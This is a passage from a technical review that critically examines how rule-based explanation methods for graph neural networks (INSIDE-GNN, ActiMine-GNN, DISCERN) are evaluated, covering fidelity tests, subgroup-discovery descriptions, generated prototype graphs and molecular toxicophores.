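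The competitors' scores also vary between papers. On DD, removing PGM-Explainer's masks lowers the probability of the original class by 0.233 in the INSIDE-GNN paper but by 0.059 in the DISCERN paper, where Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues repeat the comparison. INSIDE-GNN scores 0.490 in both, which is about twice PGM-Explainer's score in the first paper and about eight times its score in the second. On BA2, PGM-Explainer's score rises from 0.000 to 0.222, although the first paper says the method fails there because the nodes have no labels. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues do not explain either change.

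Large masks can greatly improve the results, as Kamal and colleagues found on the AIDS dataset. Masks from their exact-search rules covered 12% of the graph and lowered the probability by 0.179, while masks from their beam-search rules covered 73% and lowered it by 0.792. The larger masks also did far better in the retention test, with a loss of 0.074 instead of 0.767.

Even if a rule won a fair deletion test, the result would be evidence about the parts of the graph it matches rather than its components, because a node mask depends only on where the rule matches. A different group of components active at the same atoms would produce the same mask and the same score. Removing an atom also removes everything the network could have learned from it, whether or not the rule's components carried that information.

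### Why one class changes more easily than the other

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues also report the deletion score separately for each class. The two directions differ sharply on most datasets:

| Dataset, node mask | Class 0 changes to class 1 | Class 1 changes to class 0 |
|---|---|---|
| BA2 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| AIDS | 0.198 | 0.047 |
| BBBP | 0.981 | 0.184 |
| Mutagen | 0.795 | 0.891 |
| DD | 0.344 | 1.000 |
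| Proteins | 0.546 | 0.795 |

They explain that deletion alone cannot produce some changes. In BA2, removing edges can destroy a house (class 1), but turning a ring (class 0) into a house requires adding an edge that forms a triangle. A low score for class 0 would then reflect a limit of the test rather than a fault in the rules.

This is sensible, but INSIDE-GNN's top-5 result contradicts it. Removing a rule's five strongest edges changed the network's prediction from "ring" to "house" for 83.6% of the ring graphs, none of which can have contained a house afterwards. Removing the ten strongest edges, which include those five, changed the prediction for only 0.4%. If the network predicted "house" whenever it detected no ring, that would explain the first result but not the second, because a ring broken by removing five edges is still broken after removing ten.

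The network's outputs for damaged graphs therefore don't correspond to the presence of either shape. This makes even the score of 0.917 weaker evidence that the masks found the ring, because the search through the rules may instead have found whichever five edges happened to change the network's output.

### INSIDE-GNN in the retention test

The retention test reverses the ranking. GNNExplainer has a lower loss than INSIDE-GNN on most datasets:

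| Dataset | Share the network puts in class 1 | INSIDE-GNN, node mask | INSIDE-GNN, top 5 | GNNExplainer, weighted mask | GNNExplainer, top 5 | PGM-Explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA2 | 0.49 | 0.000 | 0.494 | 0.494 | 0.494 | 0.494 |
| AIDS | 0.81 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.012 | 0.057 | 0.806 |
| BBBP | 0.81 | 0.464 | 0.574 | 0.098 | 0.179 | 0.514 |
| Mutagen | 0.39 | 0.288 | 0.460 | 0.141 | 0.354 | 0.498 |
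| DD | 0.34 | 0.048 | 0.340 | 0.084 | 0.498 | 0.340 |
| Proteins | 0.35 | 0.196 | 0.355 | 0.036 | 0.599 | 0.355 |

In both the INSIDE-GNN and DISCERN papers, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues attribute this to building each mask from a single rule. This is plausible because one piece of a molecule may be necessary for a decision without being enough for it. The choice of masks probably matters too. INSIDE-GNN selects its masks for the deletion test, GNNExplainer optimizes its masks for retention, and each method does best on the test its masks were chosen for.

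Many of the scores in the table don't measure how good the masks are. On AIDS, every version of INSIDE-GNN's masks has a loss of exactly 0.806, and so do PGM-Explainer, Grad and PGExplainer's top-5 masks. The class split in the first column, worked out for the surrogate test, implies this same loss if the network puts every AIDS fragment in class 0. The repeated scores on BA2, DD and Proteins fit the same pattern. On these datasets, the network seems to put small fragments in the same class whatever they contain, so the test can't distinguish good fragments from bad ones. INSIDE-GNN's perfect result on BA2, which Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues call excellent, is no more informative, because its node mask keeps 99.8% of the graph.

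GNNExplainer's low losses with weighted masks are suspicious too. Its masks have a sparsity of about 0.5 on the five real datasets, which could mean that it keeps half of the edges or that it gives every edge a weight of about one half. In the second case, removing the mask and keeping only the mask would give the network nearly the same input, so the mask would not show which edges matter. The results fit the second case. On AIDS, removing GNNExplainer's mask changes 0.9% of decisions and keeping only the mask changes 1.2%. The corresponding figures are 3.7% and 3.6% on Proteins, and 8.6% and 8.4% on DD.

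With only five edges, GNNExplainer's fragments still preserve the decision more often than INSIDE-GNN's on three datasets. The lead is clear on AIDS and BBBP and smaller on Mutagen.

### ActiMine-GNN's results

Raj and Mileo report only the retention test, scored as the share of decisions that stay the same. To build a mask, they take the rule that applies to a graph, rank the nodes by how many of the rule's patterns they match, and keep the highest-ranked nodes up to a set limit. They then try versions similar to the four above and use the one with the best score. Second-layer rules scored 0.94 on BA2 with masks containing 18% of the nodes, 0.91 on AIDS with 15%, and 0.88 on BBBP with 17%.

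These averages leave out test graphs for which no node was marked. None of them comes from a deletion test, although the paper appears to report one. Raj and Mileo define infidelity as one minus fidelity, so their infidelity values of 0.06, 0.09 and 0.12 restate the fidelity results. They take these low values as evidence that removing the marked part reduces the network's confidence, but showing that would require removing it.

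They make only one explicit claim about deletion, for a BA2 rule for the ring. In their example, removing a single node breaks the ring and changes the network's answer to "house". They say this happens in 94% of the graphs to which the rule applies. The retention score for the whole layer is also 94%, so it is unclear which test they ran. A single node without labels or edges looks the same whichever graph it came from, so the network could not identify the right class from that node alone.

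The comparison with other methods is hard to trust:

| Dataset | ActiMine-GNN | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | PGM-Explainer | GNNExplainer in the INSIDE-GNN paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA2 | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.506 |
| AIDS | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.988 |
| BBBP | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.902 |

The last column is one minus the retention loss for weighted masks. GNNExplainer preserved 99% of decisions on AIDS in the earlier paper but 49% in the later one, although both papers used the same dataset and network size and reported the same accuracy. With the earlier figures, ActiMine-GNN would be slightly behind GNNExplainer on both molecular datasets. The weighted masks may have preserved so many decisions because they hid very little of the input, but GNNExplainer's top-5 masks also preserved 94% of decisions on AIDS and 82% on BBBP.

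Raj and Mileo also say that their masks are the smallest, and that PGM-Explainer keeps 85% of the nodes on AIDS and 88% on BBBP. The INSIDE-GNN paper lists PGM-Explainer's sparsity as 0.855 and 0.884 on these datasets, but it uses "sparsity" to mean the share outside the mask. Nearly all the other sparsity values for competing methods also match when truncated to two decimals. If Raj and Mileo took the values from the earlier paper without converting them, PGM-Explainer's masks contain about 15% and 12% of the graph, which would make them about as small as ActiMine-GNN's on AIDS and smaller on BBBP.

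Raj and Mileo state in the abstract that they study robustness to the activation cut-off and to the cap on the number of patterns, but the paper gives no results for any cap other than 100 patterns per layer. Its section on robustness compares the three layers. The other layers' retention scores differ from the second layer's by at most 0.08, and their shares of nodes kept differ by at most 0.13. This suggests that the choice of layer matters little, but Raj and Mileo acknowledge in their conclusion that performance can depend on the cap and on the minimum support.

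### Graphs the network has never seen

When a test cuts up a molecule, the resulting input is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the network's training data, which contains only whole molecules. The network's answer may then change because of the damage rather than the loss of the marked part. *GInX-Eval* (2023) demonstrates this problem with toxic molecules. The network classified fragments that were valid toxic structures as non-toxic because its internal vectors for them were closer to those of non-toxic molecules. The constant answers on AIDS and the broken rings on BA2 look like the same problem.

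The proposed remedies change either the network or the amount of damage to the graphs. GInX-Eval retrains the network on the altered graphs so that they are no longer unfamiliar. If the retrained network does well on fragments, the fragments contain information about the class, but the original network may never have used that information. Retraining is a particular problem for activation rules because component 6 of the retrained network may respond to different things than component 6 of the original.

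*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) leaves the network unchanged and removes a random sample of the edges in question, which keeps the altered graphs closer to the originals. A later method, F-Fidelity, combines random removal with fine-tuning, a short period of extra training that adapts the network to missing edges. Neither the INSIDE-GNN paper nor the ActiMine-GNN paper applies such a correction.

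Di Mauro and colleagues point out a further ambiguity that directly affects GCNs. Removing an edge can mean deleting it from the graph and recalculating every quantity that depends on it, or keeping the graph intact and blocking the information that passes along the edge. Deleting an edge changes the weights of the remaining edges around it. In the chain a–b–c, b receives a's vector with a weight of 0.41. Deleting the edge b–c leaves b with fewer neighbours and raises this weight to 0.5, while blocking the edge leaves it at 0.41.

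Di Mauro and colleagues tested whether this matters by ranking edges by importance under each meaning of removal, then testing both rankings under both meanings. For networks that simply add up the vectors of each node's neighbours, the two meanings gave the same results, as their proof predicts. For GCNs and networks with a related design, the result of comparing the two rankings changed with the meaning used in the test in 10 of 11 combinations of dataset and network. In nine of them, each ranking did better under the meaning used to build it. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues don't specify which meaning they used, so part of the difference between methods could come from this choice.

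These tests remain standard despite the criticism. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) evaluates a new method by deletion and retention on ten datasets, including Mutagenicity, Proteins and DD. It compares methods at fixed levels of sparsity, which at least prevents a method from scoring better by using larger masks. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) argues that the tests can favour explanations with redundant parts and that the distribution problem is especially severe for deletion. It treats comparison with known correct explanations as the better test where trustworthy ones exist. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) drops sparsity on the grounds that it rewards short explanations even if they omit critical features.

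Researchers have not agreed on a replacement. In a large benchmark, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (*Measuring What Matters*, 2026) found that no method was best on every measure and task, and say that consistent evaluation practices are still missing. Di Mauro and colleagues cite recent work in which Azzolin and colleagues construct explanations that score well without explaining the network at all. Di Mauro and colleagues recommend that researchers report exactly what they removed, how they removed it and which output they measured, and that they try the alternatives when the question doesn't settle the choice.

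## Translating rules into structures people can read

A mask shows where a rule matches in one molecule, but a chemist also wants to know what all the matching places have in common. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues therefore add a second step, redescription, which searches for a description of the matching nodes' surroundings in terms of shapes, atoms or bonds. They have tried numerical properties of the nodes, small subgraphs found in the data, and graphs generated from scratch.

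### Scoring a description

The numerical descriptions and the mined subgraphs both come from subgroup discovery, which searches for short descriptions of subsets of the data in which a chosen target is unusually common. Here the target is matching the rule. Each description P gets a score called weighted relative accuracy (WRAcc):

$$\mathrm{WRAcc}(P)=\frac{\text{examples that fit }P}{\text{all examples}}\left(\frac{\text{rule-matching examples that fit }P}{\text{examples that fit }P}-\frac{\text{rule-matching examples}}{\text{all examples}}\right)$$

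The formula is easier to interpret in another form. Let *q* be the share of examples that match the rule, *t* the share of those that fit the description, and *f* the share of the other examples that fit it too. Then

$$\mathrm{WRAcc}(P)=q\,(1-q)\,(t-f).$$

A perfect description has *t* = 1 and *f* = 0, so its score is *q*(1 − *q*), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half of the examples match the rule. The lowest possible score is −0.25. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues give it as −1, which makes middling scores look better than they are.

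The numerical descriptions use four properties of each node: its degree (number of edges), the number of triangles it belongs to, its clustering coefficient (the share of pairs of its neighbours that are themselves joined), and its betweenness centrality (the share of shortest paths between other nodes that run through it). They also use the sum and average of each property over the surrounding nodes. Each description sets a range for some of these numbers, and a standard software library searches for the ranges with the highest WRAcc.

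### The planted shapes in BA2

BA2 is the best test of this step because the right answer, a ring or a house, is known. For the six-component house rule from earlier sections, the best description is a node that has exactly two edges and is not in a triangle, but has one neighbour in a triangle. This fits the floor of the house, where each node has one edge along the floor and one up to a corner of the roof. The description scores 0.24, close to the maximum.

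That score depends on how the researchers chose their examples, and they don't explain how they did. A score of 0.24 is possible only if between 40% and 60% of the examples match the rule. The rule matches 490 graphs, so even with two matches in each it would cover only about 1,000 of the 25,000 nodes in BA2. If the researchers had included all the nodes, a perfect description would have scored 0.04, so they must have compared the matching nodes with a small sample of the others. With equal numbers of each, 0.24 means that *t* − *f* is 0.96, so as many as 4% of the other nodes could fit the description. In the full dataset that would be about 960 nodes, roughly as many as there are floor nodes.

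INSIDE-GNN found 20 rules on BA2, and the paper lists 15 descriptions that score above 0.1. The table shows some of them. Its last column follows from the geometry of the shapes and is not in the paper.

| Layer | Class of the rule | Description | WRAcc | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ring | three edges | 0.248 | many places in both classes |
| 2 | House | two edges, no triangle at the node or next to it | 0.207 | ring nodes and ordinary chains, but no node of a house |
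| 3 | House | two edges, no triangle at the node, one next to it | 0.240 | floor of the house |
| 3 | House | two edges | 0.125 | many places in both classes |
| 3 | Ring | betweenness of 0.076, and 0.37–0.39 when added up over the surroundings | 0.209 | ring nodes beside the point where the ring is attached |
| 3 | Ring | three edges, betweenness of 0.29–0.30, no triangle at the node or next to it | 0.147 | the ring node that is attached to the rest of the graph |

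The highest-scoring description has little to do with either shape. WRAcc measures how well a description fits a rule, so a rule about something as common as having three edges can score almost perfectly. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues note that the rule in the table's second row is labelled "house" but captures something not specific to houses. Its description even excludes the house, because every node of a house is either in a triangle or next to one.

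The last layer gives better results. Five of its six descriptions for the house class fit floor nodes, which is good evidence that the rules locate the planted shape. It also means five rules identify much the same place, even though INSIDE-GNN updates its background model after each rule to avoid repetition.

The rules for the ring are also better than the paper suggests. Its text gives only one example, a description based on the number of edges around a node, which scores 0.114. Two other descriptions contain betweenness values that are consistent with a ring of five nodes attached to the rest of the graph by a single edge. In a graph of 25 nodes, the 24 nodes other than the one being measured form 276 pairs. Each ring node next to the attached node lies on the shortest paths between 21 of these pairs, so its betweenness is 21/276 = 0.0761, the value in the paper. The attached node's betweenness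 is 81/276 = 0.293, which fits the last row of the table.

One of the paper's figures for the ring is probably a misprint. The paper calls the ten-component rule one of the two most discriminating but lists 137 matching graphs for it in each class, and a rule with equal numbers in both classes would not discriminate between them.

### Whether the network detects what the description says

The betweenness descriptions identify the right nodes, but the components can't be responding to betweenness itself, because it depends on the whole graph and a node's vector at layer 3 depends only on the nodes within three edges. The descriptions work here because all BA2 graphs are the same size and have the same planted shapes. If the graphs had 40 nodes, the ring nodes would have different betweenness values, and the descriptions would stop working even if the components behaved as before.

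The almost perfect description of the house has a similar problem, because a graph convolutional network can't detect triangles as such. Each layer only adds up the vectors of a node's neighbours, weighted by their numbers of edges. Every node in a triangle or a ring of six has two neighbours, so without node labels the formula gives them all the same vector.

An example that is not from the paper shows the consequence for BA2. We start with two copies of a graph that contains a house. In each copy, we remove the edge between the tip of the roof and its right-hand corner, and then we join each tip to the right-hand corner in the other copy. Every node keeps the same number of neighbours, and each new neighbour is a copy of the one it replaces, so all the vectors stay the same. With mean pooling, the network gives the combined graph exactly the same class scores as the original, although the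 two triangles have become a ring of six nodes and no house is left.

So the components behind the house rule respond to a pattern of edge counts that happens to coincide with a triangle in BA2. The description correctly identifies where the rule matches in this dataset, but it would mislead anyone who used it to predict the network's behaviour on other graphs. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues acknowledge the general problem. Because their descriptions come only from examples that do and don't match a rule, they recommend also querying the network to check that graphs fitting a description trigger the rule.

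### Toxic groups in Mutagen

Numbers of edges and triangles mean little to a chemist, so for the molecular datasets the researchers describe each rule by a subgraph. They adapted gSpan, an algorithm that lists the subgraphs occurring in a collection by growing them one edge at a time. A larger subgraph can't occur more often than the smaller one inside it, so gSpan stops extending a subgraph once it becomes too rare. This shortcut doesn't work for WRAcc, because adding an edge can raise the score by excluding examples that don't match the rule. The adapted version instead uses an upper bound on the score an extension could reach, based on the fact that an extension can't occur in more rule-matching examples than the current subgraph does and the requirement that it occur in at least ten examples in total.

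The positive examples are the ego-graphs of the matching nodes, with a radius equal to the rule's layer. The negative examples are whole molecules in which no atom matches, so the non-matching atoms of a matching molecule never serve as counterexamples. Suppose a rule responds to nitro groups, which in this dataset are mostly attached to carbon rings. A ring might then appear to describe the rule well because molecules without nitro groups have fewer rings. Using atoms from the same molecules that are near the ring but don't match the rule as negative examples would reveal the mistake. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues remove this problem in their later work on DISCERN by using the ego-graphs of non-matching nodes as negative examples.

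Several of the subgraphs that score above 0.1 for Mutagen are parts of toxicophores, structures known to make molecules toxic. Kazius, McGuire and Bursi catalogued these structures for mutagenicity in 2005. A nitrogen atom with two hydrogens is part of an aromatic amine, and a nitrogen with two oxygens is part of an aromatic nitro group. A group of six carbons is a fragment of a bay region or a K-region, which are features of molecules made of several fused carbon rings.

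This is encouraging, since the network learned only from labelled molecules. But the researchers judged the match with chemistry after seeing the results, and small fragments occur in many molecules. A nitrogen with two hydrogens occurs in every primary amine, aromatic or not, and six connected carbons occur in many harmless molecules. The researchers don't say how many of the subgraphs have no known link to mutagenicity, or how often common fragments picked at random would count as part of a toxicophore. A stronger test would fix the list of toxicophores in advance, count how many the rules pick out, and compare that with the count for random groups of components.

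The scores are also modest. Two of the Mutagen subgraphs, for rules strongly associated with mutagenicity, score 0.12 and 0.14. If half of the examples match the rule, a score of 0.12 means that *t* − *f* is 0.48. The subgraph might then occur in 70% of the matching examples and 22% of the others, which makes it a useful clue to the rule's meaning but not a definition of it.

Several rules also share the same subgraph. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. Neural networks contain a lot of redundancy, so different groups of components may do the same job. Two rules may respond to the same structure from different centres, such as the carbon and the nitrogen of one C–N bond. Or subgraphs may be unable to express how the rules differ, which would be a failure of the translation rather than a fact about the network. We can't tell which reason is right from the subgraphs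 alone.

### How DISCERN generates a graph for each rule

DISCERN follows the recommendation to involve the network. Instead of searching the data for a subgraph that goes with a rule, it builds one small graph, runs the network on it, and checks how well the vector at the centre fits the rule. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues first cap each component of the vector at 1, so that a few very strong activations don't dominate. Writing $a_k$ for 1 if component *k* is in the rule and 0 otherwise, and $\epsilon_k$ for the capped component, they try three measures of fit:

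$$\mathrm{Cosine}=\frac{\sum_k a_k\epsilon_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k \epsilon_k^2}},\qquad \mathrm{CE}(A)=\sum_k a_k\log\epsilon_k,\qquad \mathrm{RelativeCE}(A)=\mathrm{CE}(A)-\max_{r\in R}\mathrm{CE}(r)$$

Cosine is 1 if the rule's components are all equally active and no others are. Cross-entropy depends only on the rule's own components and rises as they become more active. Relative cross-entropy subtracts the best fit among a set of rules *R*, to find a graph that fits one rule and not the rest.

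The toy example from earlier sections shows how the measures differ. At node 3 of G1, components 1 and 6 are both 0.2, and component 2 is 0.1. At node 2 of G2, component 1 is 0.1, component 6 is 0.4, and components 3 and 5 are both 0.1. For the rule {1, 6}, both nodes have the same cross-entropy because 0.2 × 0.2 equals 0.1 × 0.4. The cosine is 0.94 for the first node and 0.81 for the second, where the rule's two components are less balanced and there is more activity outside the rule. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues write that their measures penalize activity outside the rule, but plain cross-entropy doesn't.

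A graph can fit a rule perfectly and still be chemical nonsense, so the score has a second part for realism. This part averages the log-probability of each bond, given the kinds of atom it joins, and adds the average log-probability of each atom's number of bonds, given its kind. The atom probabilities include an allowance for atoms with too few bonds, because a fragment of a molecule has loose ends. The full score is

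$$\mathrm{Score}=\beta\times\text{fit}+(1-\beta)\times\text{realism},$$

with β set to 0.5. The journal paper reports that graphs become more realistic as β increases, but in this formula a larger β gives realism less weight. The explanation is probably an earlier version of the work in French. There, Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues, in *Qu’est-ce que mon GNN capture vraiment ?*, define the score as the fit plus β times realism, and a larger β does favour realism.

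DISCERN looks for the best graph using Monte Carlo tree search, a method that Kamal and colleagues later used to find rules. Each step adds one bond, either between two atoms already in the graph or to a new atom. The new bond must not create a shortcut to the centre, so the graph grows outwards and its inner part keeps its structure. Each trial completes the graph by adding random bonds until it exceeds ten bonds, six atoms or the radius that the rule's layer can reach. A search of 5,000 trials takes 20 to 50 seconds per rule.

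Because of the size limit, DISCERN can't show most toxicophores whole. An aromatic nitro group, for example, has six ring carbons, a nitrogen and two oxygens, so DISCERN could produce a fragment of it at best.

### How well the generated graphs fit

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues compared DISCERN with other methods by measuring the distance between the vector of each method's best graph and the rule, written as a vector of ones and zeros. They adapted XGNN, which generates prototypes for whole classes, to target rules instead, and allowed this version, XGNN++, as many runs of the network as DISCERN. The table gives the average distance over all rules (lower is better) for the best of three XGNN++ variants and the cosine variant of DISCERN.

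| Dataset | Random graphs | Adapted gSpan | XGNN++ | DISCERN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD | 4.18 | 3.52 | 4.09 | 3.11 |
| AIDS | 4.12 | 3.62 | 3.97 | 3.18 |
| Mutagen | 4.63 | 3.90 | 4.46 | 3.47 |
| BBBP | 4.34 | 3.47 | 4.15 | 3.15 |
| Proteins | 5.32 | – | 5.15 | 4.42 |
| BA2 | 6.59 | – | 5.58 | 4.61 |

DISCERN comes closest on every dataset. gSpan has no result for Proteins and BA2, where nodes have few labels or none. The comparison with gSpan isn't quite fair, since gSpan maximizes WRAcc while DISCERN directly maximizes the fit between vector and rule. XGNN++ has the same aim as DISCERN, but it barely improves on random graphs on the first five datasets, which suggests that it didn't work properly for this task.

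The distances also changed between papers. In their short paper on DISCERN, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues report distances on Mutagen of 3.39 for DISCERN, 4.17 for gSpan and 4.48 for XGNN++. Random graphs beat both baselines, with a distance of 4.13. DISCERN has the lowest distance in both papers, but the other methods rank differently.

The distance is a poor measure of whether a graph matches a rule. A rule only requires its components to be above zero. A component with the value 3 satisfies this, but it counts as two units away from the target of 1. The distances must have been computed from uncapped values, because random graphs on BA2 average 6.59, and capped vectors of 20 components could never be more than 4.47 from a rule. A vector of zeros matches no rule, yet it is only 2.45 away from a rule with six components and 3.16 away from one with ten. On Mutagen, DISCERN's average of 3.47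 is about as far as a vector of zeros would be from a rule with 12 components. The table therefore ranks the methods but doesn't show that any of their graphs trigger the rules.

On all six datasets, the graphs DISCERN generated had a higher cosine than the best real neighbourhood in a sample of atoms that match the rule, by factors of 1.28 to 1.78 on average. The researchers take this as a sign of quality, but it also means that the graphs are exaggerations, with a purer response than any of the sampled real atoms. Such a graph can show what a group of components responds to most strongly, but it may look unlike the places where the rule usually matches.

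There is some evidence that the generated graphs resemble real neighbourhoods that match the rule more than random ones. The researchers counted the edits needed to turn a generated graph into a real neighbourhood, relative to the generated graph's size. On Mutagen, the cosine graphs were almost as far from matching neighbourhoods (0.653) as from random ones (0.660). The gap was wider for the cross-entropy graphs, at 0.610 and 0.678, and wider still on AIDS, at 0.499 and 0.654. The researchers slightly prefer cross-entropy for this reason, although cosine usually gives the smaller distance to the rule.

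The researchers also test the generated graphs as masks. For each molecule, they take the matching rules and choose the generated graph that best balances the deletion and retention tests. On Mutagen, removing the cross-entropy graphs lowered the probability of the original class by 0.360, compared with 0.582 for the node masks taken directly from the rules and 0.177 for GNNExplainer. The graph and node masks were about the same size, so translating the rules into graphs loses some of what made the original masks effective. Keeping only the generated graph lowered the probability by 0.196, slightly less than the 0.237 for node masks. The improvement in retention was much larger on AIDS, from 0.767 to 0.125, but those masks covered 28% of the molecule instead of 10%. Choosing the best graph for each molecule also makes these results look better, as it does for the node masks.

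### Examples and failures

The DISCERN papers show generated graphs for two Mutagen rules, both strongly associated with mutagenicity. For one of them, DISCERN and gSpan both find parts of a bay region or K-region. But two of DISCERN's three measures produce a hydrogen atom with two bonds, which is chemically impossible. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues point out that replacing it with two hydrogens, one on each carbon, gives a similar, realistic structure. They concede that the method does not guarantee realistic graphs.

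The realism term, as printed, should prevent this error. If no hydrogen in the dataset has more than one bond, the probability of two bonds is zero, and its logarithm is minus infinity. Either the dataset contains hydrogens with more than one bond, or the software replaces zeros with small numbers. In the second case, an impossible atom adds only one term to an average over about six atoms, so a good fit can outweigh it.

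The graphs for the other rule raise a more serious doubt. Cross-entropy gives part of an amine group, relative cross-entropy gives ammonia, and cosine gives a vinylidene group, which has two carbons and two hydrogens but no nitrogen. The central atom also differs. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues describe all three structures as toxic and treat this as support for the method. But the graphs give a single rule three different meanings, and a chemist would expect an amine and a vinylidene group to have different effects. If such different structures can all count as agreeing with chemistry, that agreement is weak evidence. Toxicity is also broader than mutagenicity, which the network learned to predict.

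DISCERN can also be too specific. If a group of components responds to any nitrogen atom, whatever surrounds it, DISCERN still draws a whole graph with particular neighbours. The researchers suggest a wildcard label for atoms whose type doesn't matter.

### Starting from a real graph

Kamal and colleagues avoid impossible atoms by starting with a real example. For each rule, they collect the graphs that match it and pick the median graph, the one with the smallest average distance to the others. They then remove one node at a time, always choosing the removal that most improves the cosine, until no removal helps.

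This requires a distance between graphs of different shapes and sizes. They use the Fused Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible. It looks for the best way to assign the nodes of one graph to those of the other. Let $\pi_{ij}$ be the share of weight assigned from node *i* of the first graph to node *j* of the second. The distance is

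$$\min_{\pi}\sum_{i,j,k,l}\Big[(1-\alpha)\,d(a_i,b_j)+\alpha\,\big|C_1(i,k)-C_2(j,l)\big|\Big]\,\pi_{ij}\,\pi_{kl},$$

where $d(a_i,b_j)$ is the difference between two nodes' labels, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ hold the lengths of the shortest paths within each graph. For the chains C–C–O and C–C–N, the best assignment pairs the atoms in order. All the path lengths then agree, and only the difference between oxygen and nitrogen adds to the distance. Kamal and colleagues set α to 0.9, so structure counts for much more than labels.

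Comparing every pair of graphs is slow, so the method approximates the median. It repeatedly draws a new graph, favouring those far from the ones already drawn, and stops when the next graph is almost identical to one of them. It then takes the median of this smaller set. For one Mutagen rule, it selected 1,239 of 3,490 graphs and cut the running time by almost 60%.

The shortcut can select a different graph from the true median. For that rule, the two were 0.8 apart, which the researchers admit seems far. They argue that the approximation may be more representative because it removes duplicates. This is debatable, since the true median occurs nine times in the set, and frequency is part of what makes a graph typical. In their example, the true median contains a nitrogen atom and the approximation doesn't. That atom matters most to a chemist trying to tell whether a rule is about amines or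 carbon chains.

The researchers ran the whole procedure on all 60 AIDS rules but report the improvement for only one. For that rule, trimming raised the cosine from 0.48 to 0.65 and left a ring of five atoms. The median graph always matches the rule because it comes from the set of graphs that match it. The trimmed graph might not, since removing an atom changes the vectors of the atoms around it, and a higher cosine doesn't ensure that every component in the rule is still active. The researchers set out to compare their graphs with DISCERN's but did so only by eye, for a single rule.

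### XGNN and the dispute over single prototypes

XGNN uses reinforcement learning to produce its class prototypes. A generator adds one edge at a time and receives a reward when the network's score for the chosen class goes up.

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues used XGNN to generate 20 graphs of at most six nodes for each class of Mutagen. Only one of the 40 occurs in any molecule in the dataset. For the others, the largest part shared with a real molecule covers 60% of the generated graph on average. Some of the graphs are non-planar (they cannot be drawn on paper without crossing edges), which is rare for molecular graphs. The one realistic graph is a carbon joined to two other carbons and a hydrogen. This fragment appears in 21,100 ego-graphs, so it seems unlikely to indicate mutagenicity.

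The researchers conclude that XGNN's graphs are unrealistic, while their own subgraphs come from the data by construction. The conclusion is right for a chemist who wants to learn about molecules, but the comparison could hardly have turned out otherwise. It also leaves out what XGNN is designed to do, because they don't report how strongly the network assigns the 40 graphs to their classes, or how it classifies the subgraphs from INSIDE-GNN. If the network classifies an impossible molecule as mutagenic with high confidence, that may be useful to know about the network, and subgraphs taken from real molecules could not show it.

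Their main objection, that one prototype can't represent a class with several causes, is convincing for Mutagen, where amines, nitro groups and fused rings can each make a molecule mutagenic. Research on networks with built-in prototypes also supports it. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) gives each class ten prototypes and finds that even that may be too few for networks of scientific citations.

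XGNN can generate more than one graph per class, and it produced 20 per class in the experiment. However, all 20 are optimised for the same objective, so nothing pushes the generator towards a second cause once it has found the first. DISCERN has the same weakness at a smaller scale, because it gives each rule one graph even though a rule may match several kinds of structure. Its advantage is that a class can have up to 30 rules, and the search favours rules that add something new.

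Later generators deal with realism more directly. *GIN-Graph* (2025) trains a generator against a second network that tries to tell generated graphs from real ones, while also maximizing the probability of the chosen class. This addresses the complaint about impossible molecules, though it still explains each class as a whole. According to its conclusion, judging whether an explanation graph is meaningful still takes human expertise and prior knowledge, a problem the rule-based methods share. XGNN is still used as a baseline. *DGPExplainer* (2026), which explains networks for graphs that change over time, adapts it because no method had been made for that purpose.

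The measures of realism are also flawed, because an explanation can be entirely realistic yet uninformative. In the French paper, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues score realism by how much of a generated graph occurs in a real molecule. The cosine version of XGNN++ gets a perfect score because it produces only single atoms.

### Whether people can use the descriptions

None of the group's five papers on activation rules and their translation reports a study with chemists or other users. The researchers themselves judged which structures were recognisable and which agreed with known chemistry.

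Kamal and colleagues adopt the definition that a model is comprehensible if a user understands it well enough to apply it by hand to new data. This would be easy to test. An experimenter could show chemists the subgraph for a rule, give them new molecules, and ask which ones match. Running the network on the same molecules would provide the correct answers. The test would also show whether the choice of translation matters, because a chemist shown the amine fragment for the second Mutagen rule would pick different molecules from one shown the vinylidene group.

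## Interventions and proofs on activation patterns in other networks

The studies of graph networks change the input and record the output, or compare rules with known structures. They don't change the components themselves, so they can't show whether a rule's components influence the decision. Among researchers who work on image classifiers and aircraft controllers, one group cut the connections of the components in its rules to see whether the decision changed. Others used solvers to prove that a pattern of active and inactive components always leads to the same output.

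### Frequency, proof and effect in a small network

A network with two inputs and four hidden components is enough to show how these kinds of evidence differ. It comes from Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*. Its two hidden layers compute

$$a=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad b=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),$$

$$c=\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5a-0.2b),\qquad d=\mathrm{ReLU}(-0.5a+0.1b).$$

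The score for class 1 is *c* − *d* and the score for class 2 is *d* − *c*. Gopinath and colleagues use five inputs as data:

| Input | a | b | c | d | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 2 |
| (4, 3) | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0.2 | 2 |

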